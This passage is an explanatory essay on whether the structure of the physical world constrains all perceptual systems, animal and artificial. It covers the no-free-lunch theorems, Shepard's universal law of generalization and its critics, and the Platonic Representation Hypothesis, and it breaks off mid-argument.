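# Does the physical structure of the world constrain every perceptual and cognitive system?

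## The question and the terms it needs

Every perceptual system, whether an animal's senses and brain or a camera wired to a computer, takes in signals from the same physical world. In that world, space has three dimensions, solid objects last from one moment to the next, and daylight varies only within a limited range. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists have asked how much these stable features constrain such systems. The features may only limit what a system can detect, or they may also make any system that performs well more likely to organize what it detects in one particular way.

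A bee in a garden sees ultraviolet light but not red, so it detects an iridescence on the petals that humans cannot see. A bat in the same garden calls and listens for echoes, which carry a branch's shape and distance but not its colour. A camera there records red, green and blue light and passes the picture to a neural network, a program tuned on photographs that people took and sorted into categories they named. The three share little raw input, but a tree trunk is an obstacle to both the bee and the bat. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is any universal way of representing the world, but they accept that echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all indicate a solid, impassable object. How far does that overlap extend, and would it hold for a machine with sensors that no animal has?

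A *regularity* is any stable pattern in the environment. Some regularities are laws of physics or follow from them. Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, points out that the 24-hour day, for example, is the same everywhere on Earth and stays the same over time because a spinning body conserves its angular momentum. Other regularities are only statistical tendencies, such as neighbouring points in a photograph usually having similar brightness.

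A *representation* is the set of internal states by which a system encodes its inputs. In a neural network, it is a list of numbers for each input. The network is a mathematical function built in layers. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) describe it as a chain of simple steps, each of which multiplies and adds the incoming numbers and then applies a nonlinear operation, such as setting every negative number to zero. The numbers that a middle layer produces for a picture of a rose are the network's representation of that picture. In *training*, a program sets the multipliers by feeding in examples, measuring the error in the output, adjusting the multipliers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating.

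Two networks will almost never produce the same numbers, so "the same representation" has to mean something looser. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare how networks arrange the same items. For each item, they find its nearest neighbours in each network and count how many the two sets share. Two networks that both place roses near tulips and far from lorries score well, even if their numbers differ. This is a thin notion of sameness, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that matching arrangements might reflect spurious correlation, and that something further has to determine what a representation is *about*. The objection is fair against anyone who concludes that two networks are right just because they agree.

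### Three claims of different strength

The *weak claim* is that physics limits what any system can sense. For example, an eye cannot respond to light that never reaches it, and a bat cannot hear an echo from a surface that returns no sound. An animal or device that reliably told objects apart with no physical signal passing between it and them would refute the claim, but nobody in this debate has offered one. The weak claim doesn't cover what happens after a signal arrives, so it could be true even if bees and bats had nothing in common.

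According to the *middle claim*, any system that succeeds at varied tasks must capture some regularities of its environment. "Varied" matters because, as Huh and colleagues concede, a system with one narrow job, such as keeping a car in its lane, may get by on shortcuts, or even on representations detached from reality. A counterexample would have to do well at many different tasks, including in situations new to it, while its internal states carried no information about the stable patterns behind those tasks. The claim does not specify which regularities a system must capture, so a bee and a bat could satisfy it by capturing different ones.

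The *strong claim* is that all sufficiently capable systems arrive at the same representation of the world. Huh and colleagues defend a version of it for neural networks, on which the common endpoint is a statistical model of the events that generate the data. (*The Concept of Representation in ML* points to a more modest reading, in which networks come to share a model of whatever structure produces their observations, without any promise that they have recovered reality itself.)

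Evidence against the strong claim is harder to specify, because a defender can attribute any difference between two systems to one of them not being good enough yet. Bosch and colleagues propose a sharper test. If the strong claim is true, the differences should look like noise, with each deficient system wrong in its own way. Differences that are systematic, serve the system's own needs, and persist as systems improve would be evidence against it. They predict, for example, that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not end up with human representations. Huh and colleagues exempt systems that receive fundamentally different information, so much of what we could learn from comparing a bee and a bat would not count against the strong claim. If a bee and a bat both steer round the trunk, that is evidence for the middle claim. It would be evidence for the strong claim only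 if their representations of the rest of the garden were also arranged alike.

### Why learning needs a structured world

The middle claim draws on the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that David Wolpert published in its best-known form in 1996. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not. These three yes-or-no features (three bits) make eight possible bowls. Each bowl is either tasty or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight. Suppose a learner has tried six of the bowls and found them all bad. Each of the other two could still be tasty or bad, so four of the 256 ways fit the results so far.

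| Truth about the two untried bowls | Score for guessing "bad, bad" | Score for guessing "tasty, tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| bad, tasty | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| tasty, bad | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| tasty, tasty | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The learner that extends the pattern and the learner that bets against it score equally well overall. The other two possible pairs of guesses produce the same scores in a different order, so no way of choosing between them helps. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. If there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible answers, and the learner has seen *m* inputs, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give any particular answer at any particular unseen input, which is always a share of 1/*k*, the same as chance.

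Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-out data. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, averaged over all possible targets, it does no better on unseen cases than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses whichever method does worst. The result depends on scoring each answer as either right or wrong. In a working-paper version, Wolpert (1995) noted that under other scoring rules, such as squared error, some algorithms have an advantage before any data come in.

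So a learner that beats chance must have an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer some generalizations over others that fit its data equally well. The guess "bad, bad" reflects a bias towards continuing patterns, which helps only in a world where patterns continue. Wolpert writes in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a hypothesis to data and then trusts it on new cases is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe.

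Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging. They argue that giving all 256 possibilities equal weight amounts to assuming that tasted bowls carry no information about untasted ones, which makes it unsurprising that nobody can learn. Wolpert did not deny that some algorithms work better in practice, but he replied that anyone using an algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that Wolpert gave no good reason for equal weights either. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that any method using only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. This is enough to rule out a universal learner that works from data alone.

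According to Ebtekar and colleagues, a system cannot acquire a bias from experience, or a species from evolution, without some bias to start with. They illustrate this with an infinite population of toy creatures. Each creature has a fixed rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and it survives the day only if it returns the number it received. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor has returned all three correctly. If the original population contained all possible rules in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 will get a new number right on day four, the same fraction as without selection. In real chemistry, however, simple circuits form more readily than complicated ones, and this initial bias lets selection produce creatures that cope with something new. The theorem therefore applies to evolution too, because evolution depends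 on the physical world to supply a bias at the outset.

### How far the actual world is from a random one

Lin and colleagues argue that the laws of physics confine the images, sounds and texts that people care about to a minuscule fraction of all conceivable data, and that neural networks happen to suit much the same fraction. They use this to explain why networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers can tell cats from dogs quite well. A greyscale photograph of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, is one of 256^1,000,000 possible images, and an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate entry for each image, far more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

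They trace this to a few properties of physical law. One of their examples is a recording of air pressure at a thousand successive moments, where each property reduces how many numbers are needed to specify the probability of every possible recording. If the logarithm of that probability contains nothing more complicated than products of two readings, 501,501 numbers are enough. If only neighbouring moments affect one another directly (locality), the figure drops to about 2,000. If the same rule also holds at every moment (symmetry), it drops to three. They add that complex things usually arise through a sequence of simpler steps, which a layered network can undo one at a time. A later thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), likewise treats locality and the building of wholes out of parts as the two key principles behind deep learning.

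Lin and colleagues admit that scrambling the variables, or observing only some of them, can destroy the simple structure that physics provides. A deeper difficulty, raised in *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), is that what a network has to learn depends on the question as well as the image, and a question about an ordinary image need not have local structure. The paper offers a more cautious explanation, that local methods are good enough for the problems that evolution made relevant. The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar systems. If the structure comes from physics, roughly the same bias should help a learner anywhere in the universe, whereas if it comes from the selection of problems, that bias should help only learners with problems like ours.

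Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue from simplicity in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Random data can rarely be compressed much, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Real datasets compress heavily. The team also took tables of data on matters such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small network of a type designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation to each other, yet the network still predicted well. Even GPT-2, an early language model, produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones before any training, when its multipliers were random, so its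 design evidently has some bias towards simplicity.

Whether a rule counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues take the three observations from their toy world, in which 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "return *x*" fits, and so does "return *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)", counting round from 18 back to 0. For an input of 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. Nearly everyone prefers the first, but a description language could make the second shorter, and any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose favouring whatever is short to describe *given the information a system already has*. If that is right, a bee and a bat start from different information and need not share a bias, even in the same environment. The replies to Wolpert make a good case that the actual world is learnable and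 that a broad bias is very useful in it. They do not show that only one bias will work, and the strong claim needs something close to that.

### From Kant to the present views

The dispute is much older than computers. Immanuel Kant held that space, time and causality are forms that the mind has before any experience and imposes on it, and that we cannot know things as they are in themselves. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz, in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), agreed that the forms precede each individual's experience but denied that they are independent of the world. He argued that evolution fitted human perception and thought to the world, just as it fitted the horse's hoof to the steppe before the foal is born and the fish's fin to water before the fish hatches. The fit is only as good as survival required, and Lorenz pointed to atomic physics,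 where everyday ideas of space and causality break down. When species with different senses register the same regularity, he compared them to independent witnesses whose accounts broadly agree, and took the agreement as evidence that the regularity is real. Even so, he could imagine a rational being that gauged quantities without ever counting, and to which "two times two equals four" would mean nothing. His view is therefore close to the middle claim and some way short of the strong one.

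Four views now dominate the argument. The psychologist Shepard held that natural selection has built universal features of the world, such as its three dimensions, into evolved minds. Huh and colleagues propose, in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman defends the interface theory, in which evolution tunes perception to survival value rather than to the structure of the world. The Umwelt view holds that each kind of system, including artificial ones, has its own perceptual world. It takes its name from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that a given organism can sense and act on.

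## The view that evolved minds reflect universal features of the world

A ground squirrel has to find its burrow, avoid hawks and wake at a useful hour. It has to learn some of the facts it needs, such as where the burrow is. Other facts, such as the length of the day, were the same for its ancestors and will be the same for its offspring. An animal that has to discover a lasting fact by trial and error loses time and makes mistakes, some of which may be fatal. Shepard therefore expected that, over many generations, genes that build in lasting facts would replace genes that require each individual to learn them.

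Some built-in facts would help only in one habitat, but Shepard concentrated on three that should matter to almost any mobile animal with good eyesight. First, solid objects persist and move through three-dimensional space. Second, natural light varies in only a few ways, which he thought might explain why human colour vision has three dimensions. Third, things of the same basic kind, such as the berries of one plant, usually have the same consequences for the animal and lie close together in the range of possible objects. He assumed that selection favours *veridical* perception, which preserves the actual structure of things.

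Shepard concluded that if a principle of mind is an adaptation to something that holds throughout the universe, the principle might be nearly as general as its source, and minds that evolved elsewhere might share it. Psychologists tend to assume that their principles apply at most to animals that evolved on Earth. Shepard expected psychological laws to be universal only when stated in terms of the right kind of space. He took this condition from Einstein, since the laws of physics look the same to every observer only when physicists write them in terms of the right kind of space. For psychology, this is a *psychological space*, a map of stimuli, inferred from behaviour, in which similar stimuli lie close together.

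This view goes further than the middle claim because it names the regularities that minds should capture and expects unrelated species to share principles. It falls short of the strong claim because two species could judge distances on their maps by the same rule and still have very different maps.

### The internal clock and the third dimension

The daily cycle is the clearest case of a fact about the world that is built into animals. Animals raised in isolation from the daily changes in light and temperature still kept to a cycle of close to 24 hours. The experiment is convincing because the behaviour continued after the regularity was removed. No one can run the same experiment on space, because a squirrel in a laboratory is still in three dimensions, and its behaviour there can't show whether it would perceive three-dimensionally without them.

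Shepard got round this by asking whether people could mentally move an object out of space when no other movement would preserve its shape. He used *apparent motion*, in which a screen alternates between showing a shape in one position and the same shape in another, and people see a single object moving back and forth. Shepard's explanation is that an object is far more likely to have moved abruptly than to have vanished just as a lookalike appeared nearby. Since nothing on the screen moves, people's brains must produce the path they see.

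Now suppose the two shapes are flat mirror images, like a letter R cut from card and its reflection. Sliding and turning the card on a tabletop will never make it match its reflection, but flipping it over will. Viewers see the shape flip in this way, rotating through depth without changing its form. A solid object would need a fourth spatial dimension to do the same. A left-hand glove cannot become a right-hand glove by rotating in ordinary space, but it could by rotating through a fourth dimension. When Shepard's displays alternated mirror-image solids made of blocks, viewers never reported a rigid motion. Typically, at least one arm of the object seemed to swivel separately. Similarly, in computer displays, people see a rigid structure in the projection of an object rotating in three dimensions, but not in the projection of one rotating in four.

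So adult perception stops at three dimensions, but these experiments don't show whether the limit is inherited. Every viewer had spent a lifetime in three-dimensional space, and someone who had learned the number of dimensions from experience would see the same things as someone born knowing it. Shepard cites Elizabeth Spelke's finding that infants are sensitive to continuity, rigidity and impenetrability before they are sensitive to gravity and inertia. This supports his case a little, but babies also get more practice with the first three properties, since every head movement changes the view according to the rules of geometry.

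In 2001 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a version of Shepard's article with several others on the same theme and dozens of commentaries. One critic, the philosopher Robert Schwartz, questioned the analogy between an internal clock and an internal geometry. He also doubted that such sparse displays reveal much about how people see motion in ordinary surroundings. Shepard had already granted that, in good viewing conditions, people generally see whatever motion is taking place, however complicated. He was interested in the default that appears when information is missing, which he thought mattered outside the laboratory too. An animal that glimpses something twice through wind-blown leaves may need to decide quickly whether it has seen one moving predator or two stationary objects.

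The path of apparent motion complicates the idea that minds reflect physics. When an object appears to move and rotate, people tend to see it follow a curve, whereas under Newton's laws the centre of a freely moving object travels in a straight line, even if the object spins. In 1989, Michael McBeath and Shepard alternated a shape between the left and right sides of a wall, in different orientations, and asked observers to adjust the height of a window in the wall until the object seemed to pass through it most convincingly. A straight path would have put the window level with the two positions, but observers placed it off that line, in the direction of a circular arc. For separations of up to 3 degrees of visual angle and rotations of up to 90 degrees, their settings were very close to the arc. With larger gaps the illusion weakened, but the average setting was still nearer to the arc than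 to the straight line.

The arc comes from geometry. According to a theorem that Michel Chasles published in 1830, any two positions of an asymmetric object determine an axis, and the object can move from one position to the other by turning about that axis while sliding along it, as a screw does. When both positions lie in a flat plane, the object only has to turn about a single point, which produces the arc. Shepard concluded that geometry is more deeply built in than mechanics. He reasoned that geometry covers more cases, since even shadows, constellations and curls of smoke keep roughly rigid shapes for a moment as an observer moves past.

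He also mentioned an explanation that relies less on the structure of the world. The screw motion takes the fewest numbers to specify, so people may see arcs simply because the brain can compute them most quickly. Both explanations fit the window settings, so the settings can't show which is right. Shepard's best-known result has the same problem.

### The universal law of generalization

A bird that eats a foul-tasting butterfly has to decide which other butterflies to avoid, and no two are exactly alike. A *generalization gradient* is a curve showing how a learned response weakens as a new stimulus differs more from the trained one. For decades, researchers plotted these gradients against physical differences between stimuli and found no common shape. Shepard (1987) pointed out that there was no reason to expect one. For example, people find red and violet light more alike than either is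 to green, even though red and violet lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, so similarity first falls and then rises as the difference in wavelength grows.

Shepard replaced the physical scale with a psychological one, using multidimensional scaling. In this method, a computer program takes judgments of how similar each pair of stimuli is and searches for an arrangement of points in which less similar pairs always lie farther apart. For 14 pure colours, the points fell almost on a circle, with red and violet near each other. When Shepard plotted similarity against distance, the result was close to an exponential curve, on which each extra unit of distance multiplies similarity by the same fraction. Data from pigeons that Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish had trained to peck at particular hues gave a curve of the same form.

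The distances and the curve can both come from the same judgments without circularity, because 14 colours make 91 pairs and an arrangement in a plane has only 28 coordinates to fit them. The method also uses only the order of the similarities, so the curve has to fall, but it could fall in a straight line, a bell shape or an exponential.

Shepard then derived the exponential from the problem that the bird faces. He assumed that each basic kind of thing occupies a connected region of psychological space. For example, one apple could change gradually into any other apple without ceasing to be an apple. After one bad butterfly, the bird knows that the region of bad butterflies includes that butterfly's position in the space, but not how large the region is or how far it extends in any direction.

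In one dimension, the region is an interval of some length *s*. If it contains the first butterfly, that butterfly is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The interval also contains a second butterfly, at distance *d* to one side, unless the first is within *d* of the end on that side. The probability that it contains both is therefore 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. If the interval is 4 units long and the butterflies are 1 unit apart, the probability is three quarters.

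The bird does not know *s*, so it has to average over the possible lengths. If it knows nothing about interval lengths except their average, the least committal assumption is the maximum-entropy distribution, with density *m*·exp(−*ms*). Long intervals are more likely than short ones to include any given butterfly, in proportion to their length. Once the bird has found one bad butterfly, the density becomes *m*²·*s*·exp(−*ms*). The average is then

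g(*d*) = ∫ (1 − *d*/*s*) · *m*²*s*·exp(−*ms*) d*s* = ∫ *m*²(*s* − *d*)·exp(−*ms*) d*s* = exp(−*md*),

where both integrals run from *d* to infinity. For the last step, write *u* for *s* − *d*. A factor of exp(−*md*) comes out, and what remains is the integral of *m*²·*u*·exp(−*mu*) from zero to infinity, which equals 1. For *m* = 1, the bird should extend its lesson with a strength of 0.37 to a butterfly at distance 1, and 0.14 to one at distance 2.

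The exact exponential depends on that choice of density. If the bird knew that every interval was 2 units long, the gradient would be a straight line, reaching 0.5 at distance 1 and zero at distance 2. But Shepard reports that any density with a finite average gives a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, and that any reasonable one comes close to an exponential. The derivation covers only the first encounter. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, add that as the animal meets more examples, its gradient should approach the true probability of the consequence at each point.

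This argument assumes very little about the physical world. It requires kinds that form connected regions, but not gravity, sunlight or three dimensions. The world has more influence on a species' psychological space than on the generalization curve. Shepard thought natural selection had adjusted each species' space until the important kinds were not, on average, stretched in any particular direction. An animal with a badly proportioned space would generalize too far along some dimensions and not far enough along others.

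### How well the law holds

Shepard found the same form in judgments of shapes, speech sounds and even Morse code signals, and Ken Cheng reported in 2000 that honeybees' generalization from one location to another supports the law. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* that most of this evidence came from small sets of simple, artificial stimuli. They tested the law with 605,019 judgments of photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it.

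An exponential curve matched the data with an average correlation of 0.96. That figure includes a correction for noise, because people's ratings varied so much that even a perfect theory could not have matched them exactly. Without the correction, the exponential explained 85% of the variation in the similarity of animals, but only 20% of the variation in the enzyme judgments about vegetables. (For those, two random halves of the ratings correlated with each other at just 0.19.)

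The results support the general shape of the curve much more clearly than its formula. In the similarity task, a straight line fit noticeably worse than the exponential, explaining 44% of the variation for fruits compared with 58%. A quadratic curve that also fell steeply and then flattened did nearly as well. In the enzyme task, which is closer to the bird's problem, even the straight line was only about two percentage points behind the exponential. The team's exponential also had an adjustable floor, which Shepard's formula does not. For the vegetable enzymes the floor was 0.38, so people still expected quite a lot of carry-over between the least similar vegetables.

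Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, researchers sorted participants by how they extended a learned response to new stimuli. In both experiments, about 27.5% generalized according to physical similarity, regardless of how they perceived the stimuli. Perception did explain the responses of 12.5% of participants in one experiment and 45% in the other. A law stated purely in terms of psychological distance should have covered both groups, but shares that vary this much between experiments are weak evidence for any conclusion.

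The most serious counterevidence to the universal law of generalization comes from gradients that are bell-shaped rather than exponential. *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (Frank, 2018) cites Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist's 2003 review of a century of generalization studies for exceptions that typically follow a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve. In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, Chater and Vitányi (2003) also acknowledge many bell-shaped results from experiments in which people or animals learn a separate response to each stimulus and sometimes confuse them.

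The two curves differ most near the trained stimulus. At a distance of 0.1, the exponential exp(−*d*) has dropped to 0.90, while the bell curve exp(−*d*²) is still at 0.99. Shepard's derivation cannot produce the bell curve's flat top, because 1 − *d*/*s* starts to fall as soon as *d* is above zero, whatever *s* is. If bell-shaped gradients are real cases of generalization, his account is wrong for those cases.

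The usual defence of Shepard's exponential law is that generalization curves with rounded peaks reflect noise in discrimination. Shepard insisted that generalization is a decision that two things, even plainly different ones, may be of the same kind, rather than a failure to tell them apart. When stimuli are hard to distinguish, however, the perceived position of each one shifts a little from one presentation to the next. If the shifts are larger than the gap between two stimuli, widening the gap slightly makes hardly any difference, and the sharp peak of the exponential becomes rounded. Chater and Vitányi find this a plausible way to reconcile the results, and credit Daniel Ennis with a useful analysis of it. Shepard had also appealed to noise in a related case. According to *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh,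 2022), he held that internal noise can turn diamond-shaped lines of equal generalization into ellipses when training includes several similar stimuli and the test comes after a delay.

This defence is testable because it implies that gradients should peak sharply when stimuli are easy to tell apart. Marjieh and colleagues used photographs that were mostly easy to tell apart, and the best-fitting curves for them were steepest near zero. The choice of scale may explain some of the other exceptions. According to *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior*, researchers often treat physical differences as if they were mental ones, and Shepard never expected a regular curve on a physical scale. On the whole, there is good evidence that gradients start steep and then flatten, but less evidence that they are exactly exponential in every species and task,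 as the word "universal" suggests.

### Does the law reveal anything about the world?

If the law is true everywhere, Shepard would count it as a case of minds reflecting the world they evolved in. Other researchers have since derived the same curve from assumptions that have little or nothing to do with the world, which makes his interpretation harder to defend.

Frank bases his derivation on how measurement works. People can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which have different zero points and units, but the choice of scale doesn't affect what anyone feels. He argues that any reasonable scale of perceived difference should also be unaffected by such changes. If adding a constant to every distance only multiplies the gradient by some factor, the gradient has to be exponential. If perceived difference also combines several dimensions that can be rotated into one another without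 changing the total, the gradient is a bell curve. He concludes that everything else in the earlier explanations is superfluous.

That conclusion is too quick. Zero distance between two stimuli means that they are the same, so it isn't a convention like the zero of the Celsius scale. Frank also proves that the exponential form is equivalent to his condition that one more unit of distance always multiplies the response by the same factor. Assuming this condition therefore amounts to assuming the law, and it leaves unexplained why perception works that way. His treatment of the bell curve has a problem too. A bell curve in distance is an exponential in *squared* distance, but squared distance doesn't behave like distance. If three points lie in a row, 1 unit apart, the squares of the two short steps add up to 2, while the square of the whole trip is 4. Shepard's law has content partly because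 it requires real distances, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Chater and Vitányi keep that requirement but define the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that can turn either one into the other. A photograph and its negative differ at every pixel but are very close by this measure, because "swap black and white" is a short program. This lets the law cover stories, sentences and other things that don't fit naturally on a map with a few dimensions.

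The derivation assumes little more than that a computer could, in principle, approximate the probabilities with which a creature confuses one item with another. Anyone with those probabilities could build an efficient code that gives shorter codewords to more common confusions. The codeword for a confusion, together with the decoding rule, is a program that leads from one item to the other, so items that a creature often confuses must be a short program apart. Each extra bit in a codeword corresponds to half the probability, which is why the law is exponential. Chater and Vitányi prove that the law then holds for almost all randomly chosen pairs of items. A creature in a universe with quite different physics would also obey it, as long as its mind was computable.

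In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, Sims (2018) starts from the fact that a nervous system can transmit only a limited amount of information about what it senses, so it makes mistakes, some worse than others. Sims shows that any system that keeps the average severity of its errors as low as its capacity allows will have a generalization gradient that falls exponentially with the severity of the error. If severity equals distance in psychological space, the result is Shepard's law.

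Sims fitted this theory to nine published experiments on subjects including taste, loudness, line length and vibrations on the skin, and the curves were almost perfectly exponential. This is weak evidence on its own, because he inferred the penalties for mistakes from the same confusions that the theory was meant to explain. His further predictions are more informative. In one experiment, people identified spoken consonants through six levels of background noise. Sims assumed that the noise reduced the information getting through but did not change the penalty for a mistake. This let him predict how steep the gradient should be at each level without adjusting anything, and the observed slopes were close. In another experiment, people identified the loudness of tones for points that they could exchange for money. When overestimates lost more points than underestimates, the inferred penalties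 were also larger for overestimates. Ordinary distance cannot represent this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

Sims also tested JPEG, the common format for compressing photographs. Compression changes some pixels slightly, and he treated each change as a confusion between the original value and the new one. The confusions fell off exponentially with the size of the error, measured in the terms that the algorithm uses to encode a picture. Shepard's explanation may still be right for birds, but the exponential curve can't be a sign of a particular evolutionary history, because JPEG produces it without having evolved by natural selection or inferring natural kinds.

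Rustom and colleagues looked for the law in a neural network and drew the opposite conclusion from Sims's. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to sort pictures of animals, many of them camouflaged, into 15 groups. They expected the network's response to a group to weaken with distance from the group's centre, as in Shepard's gradients, and took this pattern as support for the idea that the environment shapes recognition regardless of the system doing it. But when they measured from the ordinary centre of each group, responses rose with distance for some pictures and fell for others. They obtained steadily falling curves by searching for a new centre that would produce them, so the curves are little evidence about the network and even less about the environment.

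Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence of something that brains and networks share in *Bound by semanticity*. They consider a system that can register similarity only up to a certain range. It treats all items within range of a given item as equally similar to it, and the rest as equally dissimilar. Let *b* be the share of all items that fall within range of a typical item.

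The system takes two tests. In the generalization test, it gets two random items and a third, the probe, and must choose the one closer to the probe. It is always right if exactly one of the two is within range, which happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*), and otherwise it guesses, so its chance of success is ½ + *b* − *b*². In the identification test, the probe is identical to one of the two items. The system guesses only if the other item is also within range, so its chance of success is 1 − *b*/2.

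| Share of items within range (*b*) | Generalization | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| ¼ | 69% | 88% |
| ½ | 75% | 75% |
| ¾ | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

A system with a very narrow range tells items apart perfectly but cannot see which ones are alike. Widening the range improves generalization up to the halfway point, but identification keeps getting worse. More items make the problem worse. At *b* = ½, a system that has to pick the matching item out of eight succeeds only 25% of the time. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this could explain why both people and large neural networks struggle to keep track of several objects at once. A small network they trained developed a limited range without being designed to have one, and its scores closely followed the predicted curves. They report the same limits in an image-recognition network and in models that process pictures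 together with text.

If the items are evenly spread, the trade-off is the same whether they are colours, positions in a room or days of the week, though uneven spread lowers the generalization score. The trade-off would therefore apply to minds in any world, however many dimensions it had. Two very different kinds of system behave alike here because both have limited resolution, so their agreement isn't evidence that either has captured the structure of its surroundings.

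David Foster, who studies vision, made a related objection in the 2001 commentaries. Shepard had described the perception of motion and colour in similar mathematical terms and traced each to a feature of the environment. Foster suggested that the similarity might come from general rules of perceptual organization rather than from a specific adaptation in each case.

In *On the possibility of universal mental laws*, a reply to his critics, Shepard (2001) complained that they underrated how much abstraction a general law requires. He also argued that the principles of perception do not come from sensory input and that the principles of learning "are not themselves learned". The no-free-lunch results support him on learning, since a learner with no prior bias cannot begin to learn. But this shows only that some principles must come before learning. Those principles could reflect the brain's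 limits or the ways it saves resources just as easily as the world outside it.

Shepard held that the ultimate source of universal psychological laws must lie in the regularities of the world, including those that reflect abstract mathematics, such as the theory of symmetry. This broad definition let him count most of the rival derivations of these laws as further support. But mathematics is the same in every possible world, so the fact that a mind obeys a mathematical law doesn't show which world it evolved in. His two main examples, apparent motion and generalization, differ in this respect. The apparent-motion results do depend on the space in which the viewers live, because animals that evolved in four spatial dimensions would presumably see a left-hand glove flip over into a right-hand one as easily as people see a flat shape flip. Generalization may not depend on space in this way,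 since the same animals' generalization gradients could look just like a pigeon's.

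## The view that capable learning systems converge on one model of the world

Shepard expected different species to obey the same laws on different maps, whereas Huh and colleagues expect the maps to become alike, at least in neural networks. They named their Platonic Representation Hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows that outside objects cast on the wall. The networks are the prisoners, and photographs and sentences are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the senior member of the team, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that language networks and vision networks are alike because they are "both shadows of the same world".

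Two networks trained on the same photographs might agree only because both learned the quirks of those photographs. This explanation is less plausible when one network was trained only on pictures and the other only on text, so the case for the hypothesis rests mainly on such comparisons.

### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why fewer representations should be possible for better networks. One is that better networks have to perform more tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from lorries could use outline, colour or texture. If it also has to judge distances and name breeds, most of those shortcuts fail. Each new task can rule out some representations and cannot add any. But the remaining ones could still be very different, and if several of them work equally well for every task, adding tasks won't rule any of them out.

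Another reason to expect convergence is network size. If a single best representation exists, large networks can all reach it, whereas small ones may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations. A critic would dispute the assumption that there is a single best representation.

A larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which could work against convergence. Huh and colleagues answer with their third pressure, a bias towards simple fits, which they expect to strengthen as networks get bigger. The bias is real, but what counts as simple depends on the language of description, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed with their toy creatures. Two networks with very different designs might therefore be biased towards different simple solutions.

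Convergence can also happen without any of these pressures. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) studied linear networks, which only multiply and add. In such a network, one layer can distort the representation and the next can undo the distortion. Infinitely many settings therefore compute the same function, so neither the tasks nor simplicity can favour one over another. In almost all of these settings, the middle layers differ from those of another network.

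The usual way of training a neural network adjusts its multipliers after each small random batch of examples, and the resulting jitter pushes the network towards settings where the adjustments are small on average. Ziyin and Chuang proved that two networks of different depths, trained this way on differently transformed versions of the same inputs, end up with the same representation apart from rotation and scale. The match breaks down if the trainer adds a commonly used penalty on large multipliers, or if each network's data contain relevant features that the other's lack. The agreement therefore requires a particular training method as well as shared data, and that method has nothing to do with the structure of the world.

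### The mathematics of an idealized world

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument about what learning systems should converge on. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events, each of which produces a picture and a sentence. A learner receives pairs of pictures and has to tell which pairs come from events close together in time and which are random. It turns each picture into a list of numbers and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

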